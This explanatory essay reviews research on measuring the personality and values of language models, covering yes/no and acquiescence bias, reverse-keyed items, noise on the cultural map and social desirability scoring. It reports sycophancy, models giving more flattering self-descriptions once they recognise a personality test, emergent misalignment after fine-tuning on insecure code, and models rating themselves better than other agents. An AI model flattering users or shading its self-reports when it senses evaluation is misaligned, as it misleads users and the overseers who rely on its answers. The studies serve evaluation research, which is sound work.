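One possible cause is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Models may learn it because people rate agreeable answers highly. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models for sycophancy using 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and asked about both options each time. When users said they had already settled on an option, agreement rose by an average of 24 points, with increases in 105 of the models.

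When users added "right?" to their preferred choice, the average model agreed 7 points less than with a neutral question. Agreement fell most in newer models. Some older models agreed more, but much of that increase disappeared when the answer options were letters instead of "yes" and "no", so it was partly a tendency to say "yes".

Sycophancy also depends on the subject. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports at least 95% agreement with both sides of cats versus dogs, but 85% agreement with one side of a question about vegetarianism and 0% with the other. Questionnaire items usually don't include a user's opinion, so sycophancy can affect the answer only if the model treats the statement as something the user believes.

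Caution would push answers toward "no", since saying no to a proposed action often seems safer. But a cautious model should say yes when asked whether the action would be a mistake. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, used this to separate caution from a preference for the word "no". They asked 16 models whether it was wise to use a certain tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and then whether it was a mistake. Four models mainly preferred the word "no". The other twelve remained reluctant to recommend the tool even after the researchers removed that preference. These are practical questions, but the same method would work for values.

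A third explanation is that models favour words that were common in their training text. This would account for biases that vanish when letters replace the words, as Sonnet 4.5's did. But word frequencies in the original training text can't be the whole explanation, because the pretrained Llama 3.1 in Cheung and colleagues' study had no yes–no bias. Later chatbot training may have taught the model to favour "no", directly or as a side effect of teaching it to decline requests.

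The evidence doesn't show that all models lean in the same direction, and none of these explanations predicts that they would. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". Much of the disagreement between studies probably comes from their different models, subjects and ways of reversing a question. Researchers therefore can't apply a correction from legal questions or moral dilemmas to the PVQ. To measure the bias on the PVQ, they would need to add reverse-keyed portraits, which it lacks, word each one in several ways, and present the answer labels in both orders.

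## How much of the difference between models is response bias?

Response bias makes comparisons between models unfair only if it differs from model to model. The models that Braun and Huang tested leaned towards "yes" or "no" by very different amounts, so a gap between two models' scores may partly reflect a difference in bias. To find out how much of the gap is due to bias, researchers need to test many models on a questionnaire with reverse-keyed items.

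*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compares 56 instruction-tuned models with large human samples on 29 instruments. Five of the instruments were the scales of the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had answered. The other 24 measured willingness to take risks, through questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between gambles, and 1,507 people had completed them.

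Forty-six of the models were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models included three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, and Grok 4.2. In the main condition, each model received one item at a time in a new chat and had to reply with one of the valid answers.

### Separating trait from bias

Meyer and colleagues start with a formula for a single answer:

answer = m + k × (θ − m) + b + noise

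Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait and b is the response bias. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A strong tendency to worry raises the answer to "I worry about things" and lowers the answer to "I keep my cool", while a positive bias raises both. Over many items the noise roughly averages out:

forward mean = θ + b

reverse mean = 2m − θ + b

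Half the difference between the two means gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

trait = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items of a 1-to-5 scale and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed items before flipping. Its trait score is 3 + 0.6/2 = 3.3 and its bias is 7.8/2 − 3 = +0.9. The model is only slightly above the midpoint on the trait, but it leans almost a full point towards high numbers. A researcher would report a score of 4.2 using only the forward-keyed items, but 2.4 using only the reverse-keyed items after flipping.

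Acquiescence is easy to confuse with the trait being measured. The original audit behind *Probable but Not Valid* measured acquiescence as the forward-keyed mean minus the reverse-keyed mean. That index tracks the trait instead, because it is zero for a respondent who agrees with everything and large for one who follows the content. On it, GPT-5.4 mini appeared to shift towards agreement by 1.29. With a balanced index and corrected scoring of the reverse-keyed items, the shift was 0.21 of a human standard deviation. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different indexes.

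### From a correlation to a share

The same reasoning applies to differences between respondents. If people differ mainly in how much they worry, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, and the correlation between the two will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, those with high forward means will also have high reverse means, and the correlation will be positive.

Meyer and colleagues assume that trait and bias are independent. With enough items to make the noise negligible, each mean has a variance of σθ² + σb², where σθ and σb are the standard deviations of trait and bias across respondents. The covariance of the two means is σb² − σθ², so their correlation is:

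ρ = (σb² − σθ²) / (σb² + σθ²)

Adding 1 and dividing by 2 gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

bias share = σb² / (σθ² + σb²) = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of −1 means respondents differ only in the trait, 0 means trait and bias contribute equally, and +1 means respondents differ only in bias. The table shows the correlations for the personality questionnaire.

| Trait | People | All 56 models | Without five constant models |
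|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

Bias therefore accounts for 81–90% of the variance between models and 9–16% of the variance between people. The last column leaves out five models that gave the same number for all 300 items, including Llama 3.2 1B and the 30-billion-parameter TildeOpen. Without them, bias still accounts for roughly 78–87% of the variance between models.

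These estimates are less precise than they look. The 95% confidence interval for the models' agreeableness correlation is 0.42 to 0.75, or a bias share of 71% to 88%. The interval also assumes the models are independent, but the panel includes several sizes of the same model.

Some models were biased towards high numbers and others towards low ones. Meyer and colleagues therefore doubt that acquiescence or sycophancy is the main cause, since either should bias most models in the same direction. Their b covers any consistent tendency towards one end of the scale, whether the model favours a number, a position or the answer "accurate".

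### Why a biased scale looks reliable

Meyer and colleagues coined the term response orthogonality for the proportion of an instrument's items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions. For a model that tends to agree, these are the reverse-keyed items. Trait and bias are easiest to separate when the proportion is one half. A scale with only reverse-keyed items confounds them as much as one with only forward-keyed items.

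Psychologists often judge a scale by its internal consistency, meaning how strongly its items correlate with one another after flipping. The usual summary is Cronbach's alpha:

α = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. In the 56 models, r averaged 0.61 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items. For a ten-item scale, that gives an alpha of 0.94, which most psychologists would take as good evidence that the items measure one thing. But on balanced instruments r fell to about zero, and on one task alpha was −0.52.

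Across the 29 instruments, orthogonality and internal consistency correlated at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. Counting pairs of items shows why. If models differed only in bias and there were no noise, then after flipping the scores on reverse-keyed items, two items with the same key would correlate at 1 and two with opposite keys at −1. A ten-item scale has 45 pairs.

| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Pairs with the same key | Pairs with opposite keys | Average correlation |
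|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 36 | 9 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 24 | 21 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | −0.11 |

A panel of models with no trait differences would show excellent consistency on a forward-keyed scale and slightly negative consistency on a balanced one. The PVQ has an orthogonality of zero, so a high alpha on its portraits is poor evidence that a model holds the value they are meant to measure.

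The pattern held across ten ways of prompting the models, with the correlation staying between −0.83 and −0.95. These varied whether the models saw earlier items, whether the researchers used written answers or probabilities, and which end of the scale came first. Overlooked negations don't explain the pattern either. When Meyer and colleagues dropped the reverse-keyed personality items that contained a negation, the correlations between forward and reverse means changed by at most 0.08.

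### Better models and an unclear unit

The larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than the smaller ones, and the relationship wasn't statistically significant for any personality trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones, and the difference was statistically significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. The proprietary models' typical bias matched the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about double the median person's for openness and extraversion.

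Meyer and colleagues nevertheless place even the best models outside the human range, partly because they also compare the models with an "average human". Averaging thousands of people removes random error, but it also cancels out their opposite tendencies to agree or disagree, so this average human is less biased than most actual people. The median person seems a fairer standard, and the proprietary models do reasonably well against it on some traits.

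The published bias figures need careful interpretation because their unit isn't stated. The mean absolute bias is 0.09 for the average human, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open-weight models, with individual models ranging from 0.15 to 0.99. These figures accompany a comparison of forward-only and reverse-only scores, both rescaled to 0–1. The gap between two such scores is twice the bias and can't exceed 1, so a bias on that scale can't exceed 0.5, but some of the published figures do.

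The figures might be the gaps themselves or points on the original scale. On a 1-to-5 scale, the proprietary models' 0.23 would mean a bias of 0.46 points in the first case and 0.23 points in the second. The second reading is harder to apply because some tasks offer only two options and have no comparable points. Either way, the proprietary models had about half the bias of the open-weight ones, and bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on personality (0.30).

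### What the 81–90% is a share of

The bias share is a ratio, so it depends on how much the models' traits differ as well as on how biased they are. Take a bias with a standard deviation of half a point:

- If the trait has a standard deviation of 1.0, the bias share is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1.00) = 20%.
- If the trait has a standard deviation of 0.2, the share is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 86%.

The bias is equally large in both cases. Companies train their chatbots to be helpful in similar ways, so one would expect the models' traits to differ little and bias to make up a large share of the difference between them, even if the models were no more biased than people.

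Similarity can't be the whole explanation. Models trained to be agreeable should cluster near the top of the agreeableness scale, but the models clustered near the midpoint on all five traits. Answering without regard to content produces the same result. For example, a model that always answers 5 has equal forward and reverse means, so its estimated trait is exactly 3, the midpoint. Many of these models' answers therefore seem to have depended little on what the items said. This may be partly because half of the models had no more than about 7.5 billion parameters.

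The bias share is a share of the difference between models, not of any one model's score. In this invented example, four models rate statements about kindness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Trait | Bias | Score from forward-keyed items | Score from reverse-keyed items, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | −0.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| B | 4.3 | −0.5 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| C | 4.1 | +0.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| D | 4.3 | +0.5 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

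The bias share here is 96%. Comparing the models on forward-keyed items alone would be a mistake, because C and D look kinder than A and B on those items but less kind on the reverse-keyed ones. But all four models are clearly on the kind side of the scale on both sets of items, so the 96% does not mean that their kindness is an artifact.

Balanced keying also removes most of the bias from the final score. If p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items, the score after flipping is:

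score = θ + (1 − 2p) × b

The neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so only a tenth of the bias remains in the score. With the standard deviations from the second case above, bias would then cause about 6% of the variance in scores, not 86%. The 81–90% figure applies to answers to items that all have the same key. It is therefore less of a concern for the IPIP-NEO-300 than for an instrument like the PVQ, which has no reverse-keyed items (p = 0), so the whole bias enters the raw score. Even on the PVQ, a uniform bias would usually leave the ranking of values within a model unchanged.

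The formula can also count a sincere answer as bias. A model might reject both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" on the grounds that it has no feelings. The formula would then label it a nay-sayer, even though it had read both items correctly. Meyer and colleagues recognise that items such as "I like to go to parties" may not suit a language model. But rejecting such items would only bias answers towards the low end of the scale, and many models leaned towards the high end.

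None of the 29 instruments measured values. Meyer and colleagues ran the proprietary models in April and May 2026, and no one appears to have repeated the test since with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed value items. It is therefore unknown how much of the difference between models' measured values is response bias.

### Signs of real differences

Other studies suggest that models do differ in ways a general pull towards one end of the scale can't explain. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how concrete, funny or masculine each word is. They collected about 75 million ratings and split each one into parts:

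rating = average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The "word" part is what all the models agree on, and the "model" part is a model's consistent tendency to rate every word higher or lower. The "model × word" part is the remainder, where a particular model rates a particular word unusually. It accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. These unusual ratings were also consistent within a model, in that its unusual ratings on one quality were easier to predict from its own ratings on the other 13 than from another model's.

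The 16.9% can't be compared with the 81–90%, because it is a share of all the variation in the ratings, including differences between words. The method also has to treat every consistent difference between models as bias. The measured bias was large for ratings of how strongly a word relates to morality, but a model that really does associate more words with morality would produce the same pattern.

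*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) describes the main component on which models differ across 45 human questionnaires. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) started from that component to build a two-scale questionnaire for models in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*. One scale covers claims to distress, loss of control and flaws, and the other covers warmth, absorption and meaning. Only four of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed, so two thirds of any response bias would remain in the scores.

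The correlation between the two scales was only 0.27 across different versions of the questionnaire, compared with 0.84 between versions of the same scale. A general tendency to agree should make models that score high on one scale also score high on the other. The low correlation between scales is therefore good evidence that a uniform bias isn't the main source of the differences between models, though it doesn't rule out a bias that depends on the content.

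The 41 models that Plisiecki and colleagues retested after eight months also gave very similar scores, with a correlation of 0.93. That is weaker evidence, because a response bias can be just as stable. The same applies to *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026), in which nine models answered seven questionnaires five times in both Chinese and English. The answers were repeatable enough to identify the model that gave them, but a model that always favours high numbers would be easy to identify too.

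### Reversing the labels on half the items

Writing good reverse-keyed items is hard, so Meyer and colleagues propose an easier remedy that no one has yet tested. The researcher leaves the items unchanged but reverses the response scale on half of them. Reversing the scale on every item doesn't help, because the bias still affects them all in the same way.

Suppose a model's unbiased answer to a PVQ portrait would be 4 out of 6, but response bias raises its answers by one point. With the normal labels, it answers 5. With the labels reversed, its unbiased answer would be 3, but it answers 4, which the researcher converts back to 7 − 4 = 3. Two portraits of the same value, one with each set of labels, average (5 + 3)/2 = 4.

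This would give the PVQ an orthogonality of one half without new portraits or extra prompts. However, each of the PVQ-RR's nineteen values has three portraits, which can't be split evenly between normal and reversed scales. With two normal scales and one reversed, a third of the bias would remain in the value's score, so the researcher would need a second run with the directions swapped.

The proposal also has a more basic limit, which is that it works for a pull towards certain numbers or positions but not for a tendency to claim likeness whatever the portrait describes. A model with that tendency would choose "like me" at whichever end of the scale it appeared. GPT-5.6 Luna might do this on the PVQ, since it leaned towards the affirmative verdict in some of Huang's tests even when the answers were letters. Only portraits with the opposite content could reveal such a tendency.

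### Noise on the cultural map

A different threat to comparisons on the cultural map is that one model's answers vary. Nguyen and Ahmad compared this variation with the spread between models by calculating a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The ratio is the standard deviation of a model's answers across random seeds plus the standard deviation of its answers across the 30 versions of the instructions, divided by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. For GPT-4o on abortion, it is (1.03 + 0.98)/1.46 = 1.38. A ratio above 1 means that a single answer can't reliably distinguish the model from the average of the group. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question, and the median was 0.87.

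Nguyen and Ahmad deliberately chose a strict formula. Independent errors partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. For GPT-4o on abortion, this gives 1.42 instead of 2.01 and lowers the ratio to 0.97. The same change across Nguyen and Ahmad's full table still leaves about 37 combinations, almost a third, above 1.

The 30 versions combined ten descriptions of the respondent with three tones. The neutral tone only introduced the question, the friendly one invited the model to "share your honest thoughts", and the combative one told it to answer "directly and decisively". Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from one another, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer to the first version differed from its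 answers to 25 of the other 29.

This variation comes from prompt wording and random sampling, so it isn't response style in the strict sense. A model that always chose the highest number would have a ratio of zero on every question, because neither the seed nor the tone would change its answer. Nguyen and Ahmad also never varied the order of the options, the numbers attached to them or the keying of the questions. Varying these would expose a response style.

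The most repeatable models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-3B, both had a median ratio of zero. Yet of the ten models with a position on the map, GPT-4o-mini was by far the furthest towards self-expression, at 6.05, and Qwen2.5-3B was the furthest towards secular values, at 3.96. Those positions could be real, or they could come from a steady response bias.

The distinction isn't sharp, because tone can act through response style. For example, an instruction to answer "decisively" may push a model towards the ends of the scale. A shift that affects all models similarly may leave their order unchanged, as Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) found in *GYROval* when they changed the role, topic and language of their questions.

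Noise and bias also need different remedies. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, explains that the error from prompt wording shrinks as researchers average over more wordings. If the 30 versions were independent, averaging over them would reduce GPT-4o's standard deviation on abortion from 0.98 to about 0.98/√30 = 0.18. The true reduction is probably smaller, because there were only three tones. Averaging over rewordings would not reduce a bias of +0.9 if they all kept the same scale and keys.

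Changing the symbols for the answer options may affect a model's answers even more than rewording the instructions. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave 13 small open-weight models two personality questionnaires while varying the persona's description, the task instruction, the item's wording and the option symbols, such as 1–5 or A–E. In most of the models, changing the instruction or the symbols moved the answers more than paraphrasing the item or the persona did. Nguyen and Ahmad kept the symbols fixed, so their ratios probably understate how much a model's place on the map depends on the form of the question.

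## Is answering in a socially desirable way an artifact or a value?

Socially desirable responding, or trying to look good, depends on an item's content, unlike a preference for high numbers or for the last option. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Allen Edwards, who observed in the 1950s that people endorse desirable statements about themselves and reject undesirable ones.

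Psychologists look for this tendency with statements that are almost too good to be true. One from the Marlowe–Crowne scale is "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". A person who agrees is probably flattering themselves, but a chatbot that apologises whenever a user corrects it might be answering accurately.

### Why balanced keying doesn't remove it

Acquiescence raises the answers to "I respect others" and "I contradict others" alike, so the two effects cancel after flipping. Desirability raises the first answer and lowers the second, exactly as real agreeableness would. With d for the pull towards the desirable answer and the other symbols as in Meyer and colleagues' formula, the averages become:

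forward mean = θ + d + b

reverse mean = 2m − θ − d + b

Subtracting the reverse-keyed average from the forward-keyed average, halving the result and adding the scale midpoint gives θ + d, the trait plus the effect of desirability. The response bias b cancels out, but d is counted as part of the trait. Suppose a model's agreeableness is 3.3 on a 1-to-5 scale, it has no response bias, and desirability shifts its answers 0.8 points toward agreeableness. It averages 4.1 on the forward-keyed items and 1.9 on the reverse-keyed ones, so the formula gives a trait score of 4.1 and a bias of zero.

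The 81–90% of differences between models that Meyer and colleagues attribute to bias therefore doesn't include social desirability. Any differences in desirability are in the remaining 10–19%, which they count as trait.

Answering in a socially desirable way is more likely than a uniform bias to change the ranking of a model's values. For example, it could add half a point to benevolence and take half a point off power.

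### When a model can tell it is taking a test

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Aadesh Salecha and colleagues gave models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. They varied the number of items per prompt and started a new conversation for every batch. With one item per prompt, a model had little evidence that it was taking a personality test. With five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time.

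GPT-4's scores moved in the flattering direction on all five traits. The last column divides each change by the standard deviation among people.

| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
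| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average change was 1.20 standard deviations. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference. Between one and ten items per prompt, the larger and newer models generally shifted more. Llama 3 shifted by 0.98 standard deviations and Llama 2 by 0.18.

Four of the five one-item scores are within about a third of a point of 3, the middle of the scale, which is also where a model would score if it hardly responded to content. So we can't assume that the one-item scores are GPT-4's honest answers and the rest are flattery. GPT-4 may have given non-committal answers to isolated items and more definite ones once it had some context.

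A further test addresses part of this objection. When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that a single item came from a Big Five survey, its answers shifted about as much as when it saw five items together, which can't be explained by prompt length or neighbouring items. But the label might still have prompted GPT-4 to take firmer positions rather than to present itself favourably.

The researchers also rewrote the items to test whether acquiescence caused the shift. The shift was 1.22 standard deviations with the standard mixture of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, 1.15 with all items forward-keyed, and 0.54 with all items reverse-keyed. The researchers conclude that acquiescence can't be the whole explanation. It may explain little of the shift, because if it caused the gap between 1.15 and 0.54, the result for the mixture should fall between them, but it is slightly above both. The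 negations in the reverse-keyed items may have weakened the answers instead.

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) applied a similar design to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1. The models played a random member of the public and answered questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle, receiving either one item per prompt or the whole questionnaire at once. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the model gave significantly more socially desirable answers when it received the whole questionnaire. GPT-4o's anxiety score, for example, fell from 13.0 to 7.6 out of 21.

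However, the average anxiety score in the general population is about 3, so a score of 13 is far from typical, and the more desirable answer was also the more accurate one. On the lifestyle questionnaire, where higher scores are healthier, the four models scored 60 to 64 on isolated items and 71 to 75 on the full questionnaire. The published human average is 74. The full questionnaire may have led the models to make the person they were playing look better, or it may have made it easier to identify what was being measured and reproduce typical human scores.

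O'Malley acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of awareness of being evaluated from other effects of a longer prompt, such as models giving fewer middling answers than they do when they see each item alone. The results on the drinking questionnaire are hard to explain with any single account, because GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when it saw all the items, while GPT-4o hardly changed.

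Newer models still describe themselves favourably. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 averaged 4.69 on conscientiousness and 2.11 on neuroticism, compared with 3.55 and 3.04 for people. But it scored 3.10 on extraversion, about the same as people and well below GPT-3.5's 3.78. A general tendency to give socially desirable answers should have raised extraversion too, since Salecha and colleagues count it among the desirable traits. Perhaps GPT-5's answers fit a picture of a good assistant as conscientious and calm but not especially outgoing. That picture could reflect the model's character or only what it treats as the right answer.

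### One component across 45 questionnaires

If social desirability affects every questionnaire, models that give socially desirable answers on one should also do so on the others. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* tests this on 50 models with 45 questionnaires, on subjects from empathy and anxiety to values. The models received one item at a time and were not assigned a persona. The researchers combined each model's answers to a questionnaire into one score, weighting the items by how strongly they correlated with each other, and ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores.

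The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in those scores, and the second for 12.0%. So the 45 questionnaires, though about different things, largely ranked the models on the same dimension. Models from the same company could score very differently on the first component. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, the lowest score of any model.

The researchers call this component the "Pinocchio dimension" because they think it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have inner experiences. When they told the models to answer as a typical human, the typical variance between models fell by about 61%. Each model's score on the items where disagreement fell most correlated at 0.86 with its score on the component. Models seem to agree fairly well about what people feel but to disagree about whether to claim such feelings for themselves.

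To test this reading, three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, including how much an item concerns inner life and how good it makes the respondent look (social desirability). For 289 of these items, the researchers could calculate how strongly the models' answers were associated with the component. In a regression predicting this association from all six ratings, the standardised coefficient was +0.23 for inner-life content and −0.41 for social desirability. Models that score high on the component thus tend to endorse statements about inner life, while low-scoring models tend to endorse statements that make them look good.

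Together, the six ratings, including desirability, explained 22.1% of the variance in the correlations between items and the component, leaving most of it unexplained. This figure describes differences between items, not between models, so multiplying it by the 47.1% doesn't give a share of the scores.

The study's other evidence linking the component to social desirability is weaker than it looks. The component correlated at 0.91 with the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, a questionnaire designed to catch self-flattery, but it correlated even more strongly with questionnaires on empathy (0.95) and mindfulness (0.94). The researchers also built the inventory's score from the models' own answer patterns instead of the official scoring key.

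The direction in which items were scored may also have blurred the result. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, which usually score "very true for me" as 1 and "very false for me" as 4. If the researchers kept that order, a high number on "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit" means disagreement, and the item has the wrong sign in the regression. Correcting this could strengthen the links with inner life and desirability.

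### Pairing equally attractive statements

One way to keep desirability out of a score is to make the respondent choose between two statements that sound equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) uses such a questionnaire for the Big Five. Li and colleagues had matched their forced-choice statements for desirability, but Okada's team matched theirs more closely and measured how much faking remained.

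GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of each statement from 1 to 9. Their ratings of a separate list of adjectives correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs of statements, each combining two traits. The desirability ratings within a pair differed by 0.03 points on average and by 0.18 at most.

| Left statement | Desirability | Right statement | Desirability |
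|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all people equally | 9.00 | Complete tasks successfully | 9.00 |
| Am the life of the party | 6.47 | Enjoy wild flights of fantasy | 6.45 |
| Cut others to pieces | 1.00 | Dislike myself | 1.02 |

The respondent answers on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate".

Counting how often each trait wins would be a poor way to score this. Every point for one trait is a point lost by another, so all respondents have the same total and nobody can be high on everything. Thurstonian scoring, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, instead works backwards from the choices to the traits. It assumes that each statement has a utility, meaning how well it fits the respondent:

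utility = a × trait

The weight a shows how closely the statement is tied to its trait, and it is negative for reverse-keyed statements. The comparison depends on the difference between the two utilities:

signal = (right utility − left utility) / √2

probability of answering k or higher = σ(signal − threshold for k)

Here σ is the logistic function. Each pair has its own six thresholds, which separate the seven answers. A program estimates the weights, thresholds and traits together from everyone's answers.

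In the first pair in the table, both weights equal 1. A respondent with an agreeableness of 1.0 and a conscientiousness of 0.3 has a signal of (0.3 − 1.0)/√2 = −0.49, which favours the left statement. If the respondent tries to look good and adds 1.5 to both utilities, the signal is (1.8 − 2.5)/√2, which is still −0.49. On a rating scale, the same change would have raised both answers.

Okada and colleagues tried this on nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 fictional people whose Big Five profiles the researchers had set in advance. It answered the same 60 statements as ratings and as 30 pairs, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to make the best possible impression. The effect of faking on each trait was:

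effect = average change across personas / standard deviation of the changes

Nine models and five traits gave 45 comparisons per format. All 45 shifts were significant and in the desirable direction under the rating format, but only 4 were significant under forced choice. A shift that isn't significant with 50 personas may not be zero, and some models still had effects large enough to matter.

Despite the improvement, forced-choice scores usually correlated less strongly than rating scores with the profiles that the researchers had assigned, although most of the forced-choice correlations were still at least 0.50. This may be partly because forced choice produced 30 answers instead of 60.

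These results show how much each format allows a model to fake its answers when instructed to, but not how much its answers exaggerate its good qualities by default. A model that gives glowing answers after being told to make a good impression is following instructions, and in this experiment it was describing a fictional person. Okada and colleagues call the instruction a stress test.

Matching also removes the general tendency to look good even when it is accurate, and this limitation matters more for the question of artifact or value. In all 30 pairs, either both statements point towards the desirable end of their traits or both point away from it. The questionnaire can therefore show that a model is more agreeable than conscientious, but it has trouble showing that a model is better than average on everything. In the example above, a respondent who really is 1.5 points higher on both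 traits has the same signal, −0.49, as the one who is faking.

That makes the method useful for ranking traits within a model, but much less useful for deciding whether the model is as good as its answers suggest. The method would also be harder to apply to values. To pair a portrait of someone who helps others with an equally attractive portrait of someone who seeks power, the researcher would have to make helping sound dull or power sound noble, and might then be measuring something other than the intended values.

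### A kind model or a good answer

Companies train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless. If the training works, the model is kind and should describe itself that way. Subtracting desirability from its score would then remove what the researcher wants to measure, much as correcting for acquiescence can remove some of a culture's concern for harmony from its scores. Schwartz defines values as beliefs about desirable goals, so a respondent who rates benevolence highly because it is desirable has done part of what the questionnaire asks.

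The other possibility is that training has taught the model what a good answer looks like without making it act that way. People can know perfectly well that they should admit their mistakes and still not do it.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* offers some evidence for this less flattering view. Survey researchers often hide the purpose of a study on prejudice by asking about invented people whose nationality, religion and job vary at random. When German respondents rated how close they could imagine being to such a person, they gave lower ratings to Muslims and people from mainly Muslim countries. Some of the eleven language models, by contrast, rated Syrians above Poles or Ukrainians. Such reversals were strongest in instruction-tuned models, which suggests that the models learned during later training to respond favourably when a prompt names a marginalised group. Yet negative biases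 against marginalised groups persisted in tasks that measured them less openly.

Fine-tuning experiments provide evidence for the other side. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, and both made the models more harmful in general. The researchers then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they asked each model whether it was, for example, good or evil. In one indirect method, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages that stood for the two traits.

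| Stage of training | Harmfulness of replies (0 to 1) | Self-rated harmfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After retraining on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 versions of the models, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79. A model that always gave the most desirable answer would have kept describing itself as good, so self-descriptions can reflect a change in character even when the result is unflattering.

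The trivia models are weaker evidence because they had learned to give wrong answers, and "I am harmful" could have been another wrong answer. The insecure code is better evidence because it contained no false statements about the world. The second row of the table also fits the idea that models learn to give a good answer about themselves. Retraining brought the trivia models' self-ratings most of the way back to normal, but their replies remained considerably more harmful than normal. This gap between self-ratings and replies came from the two smaller models. Part of it may reflect the scoring, which counted only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt.

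### Evidence that could tell them apart

A high score for kindness could reflect either a value the model holds or a tendency to choose the socially desirable answer. To tell which, researchers need to test the model in situations where the two would lead to different responses.

One approach is to change who the question is about. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked the same about "capable AI agents in general". On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for agents in general. On a test of ability, where a high rate is desirable, they predicted a higher rate for themselves.

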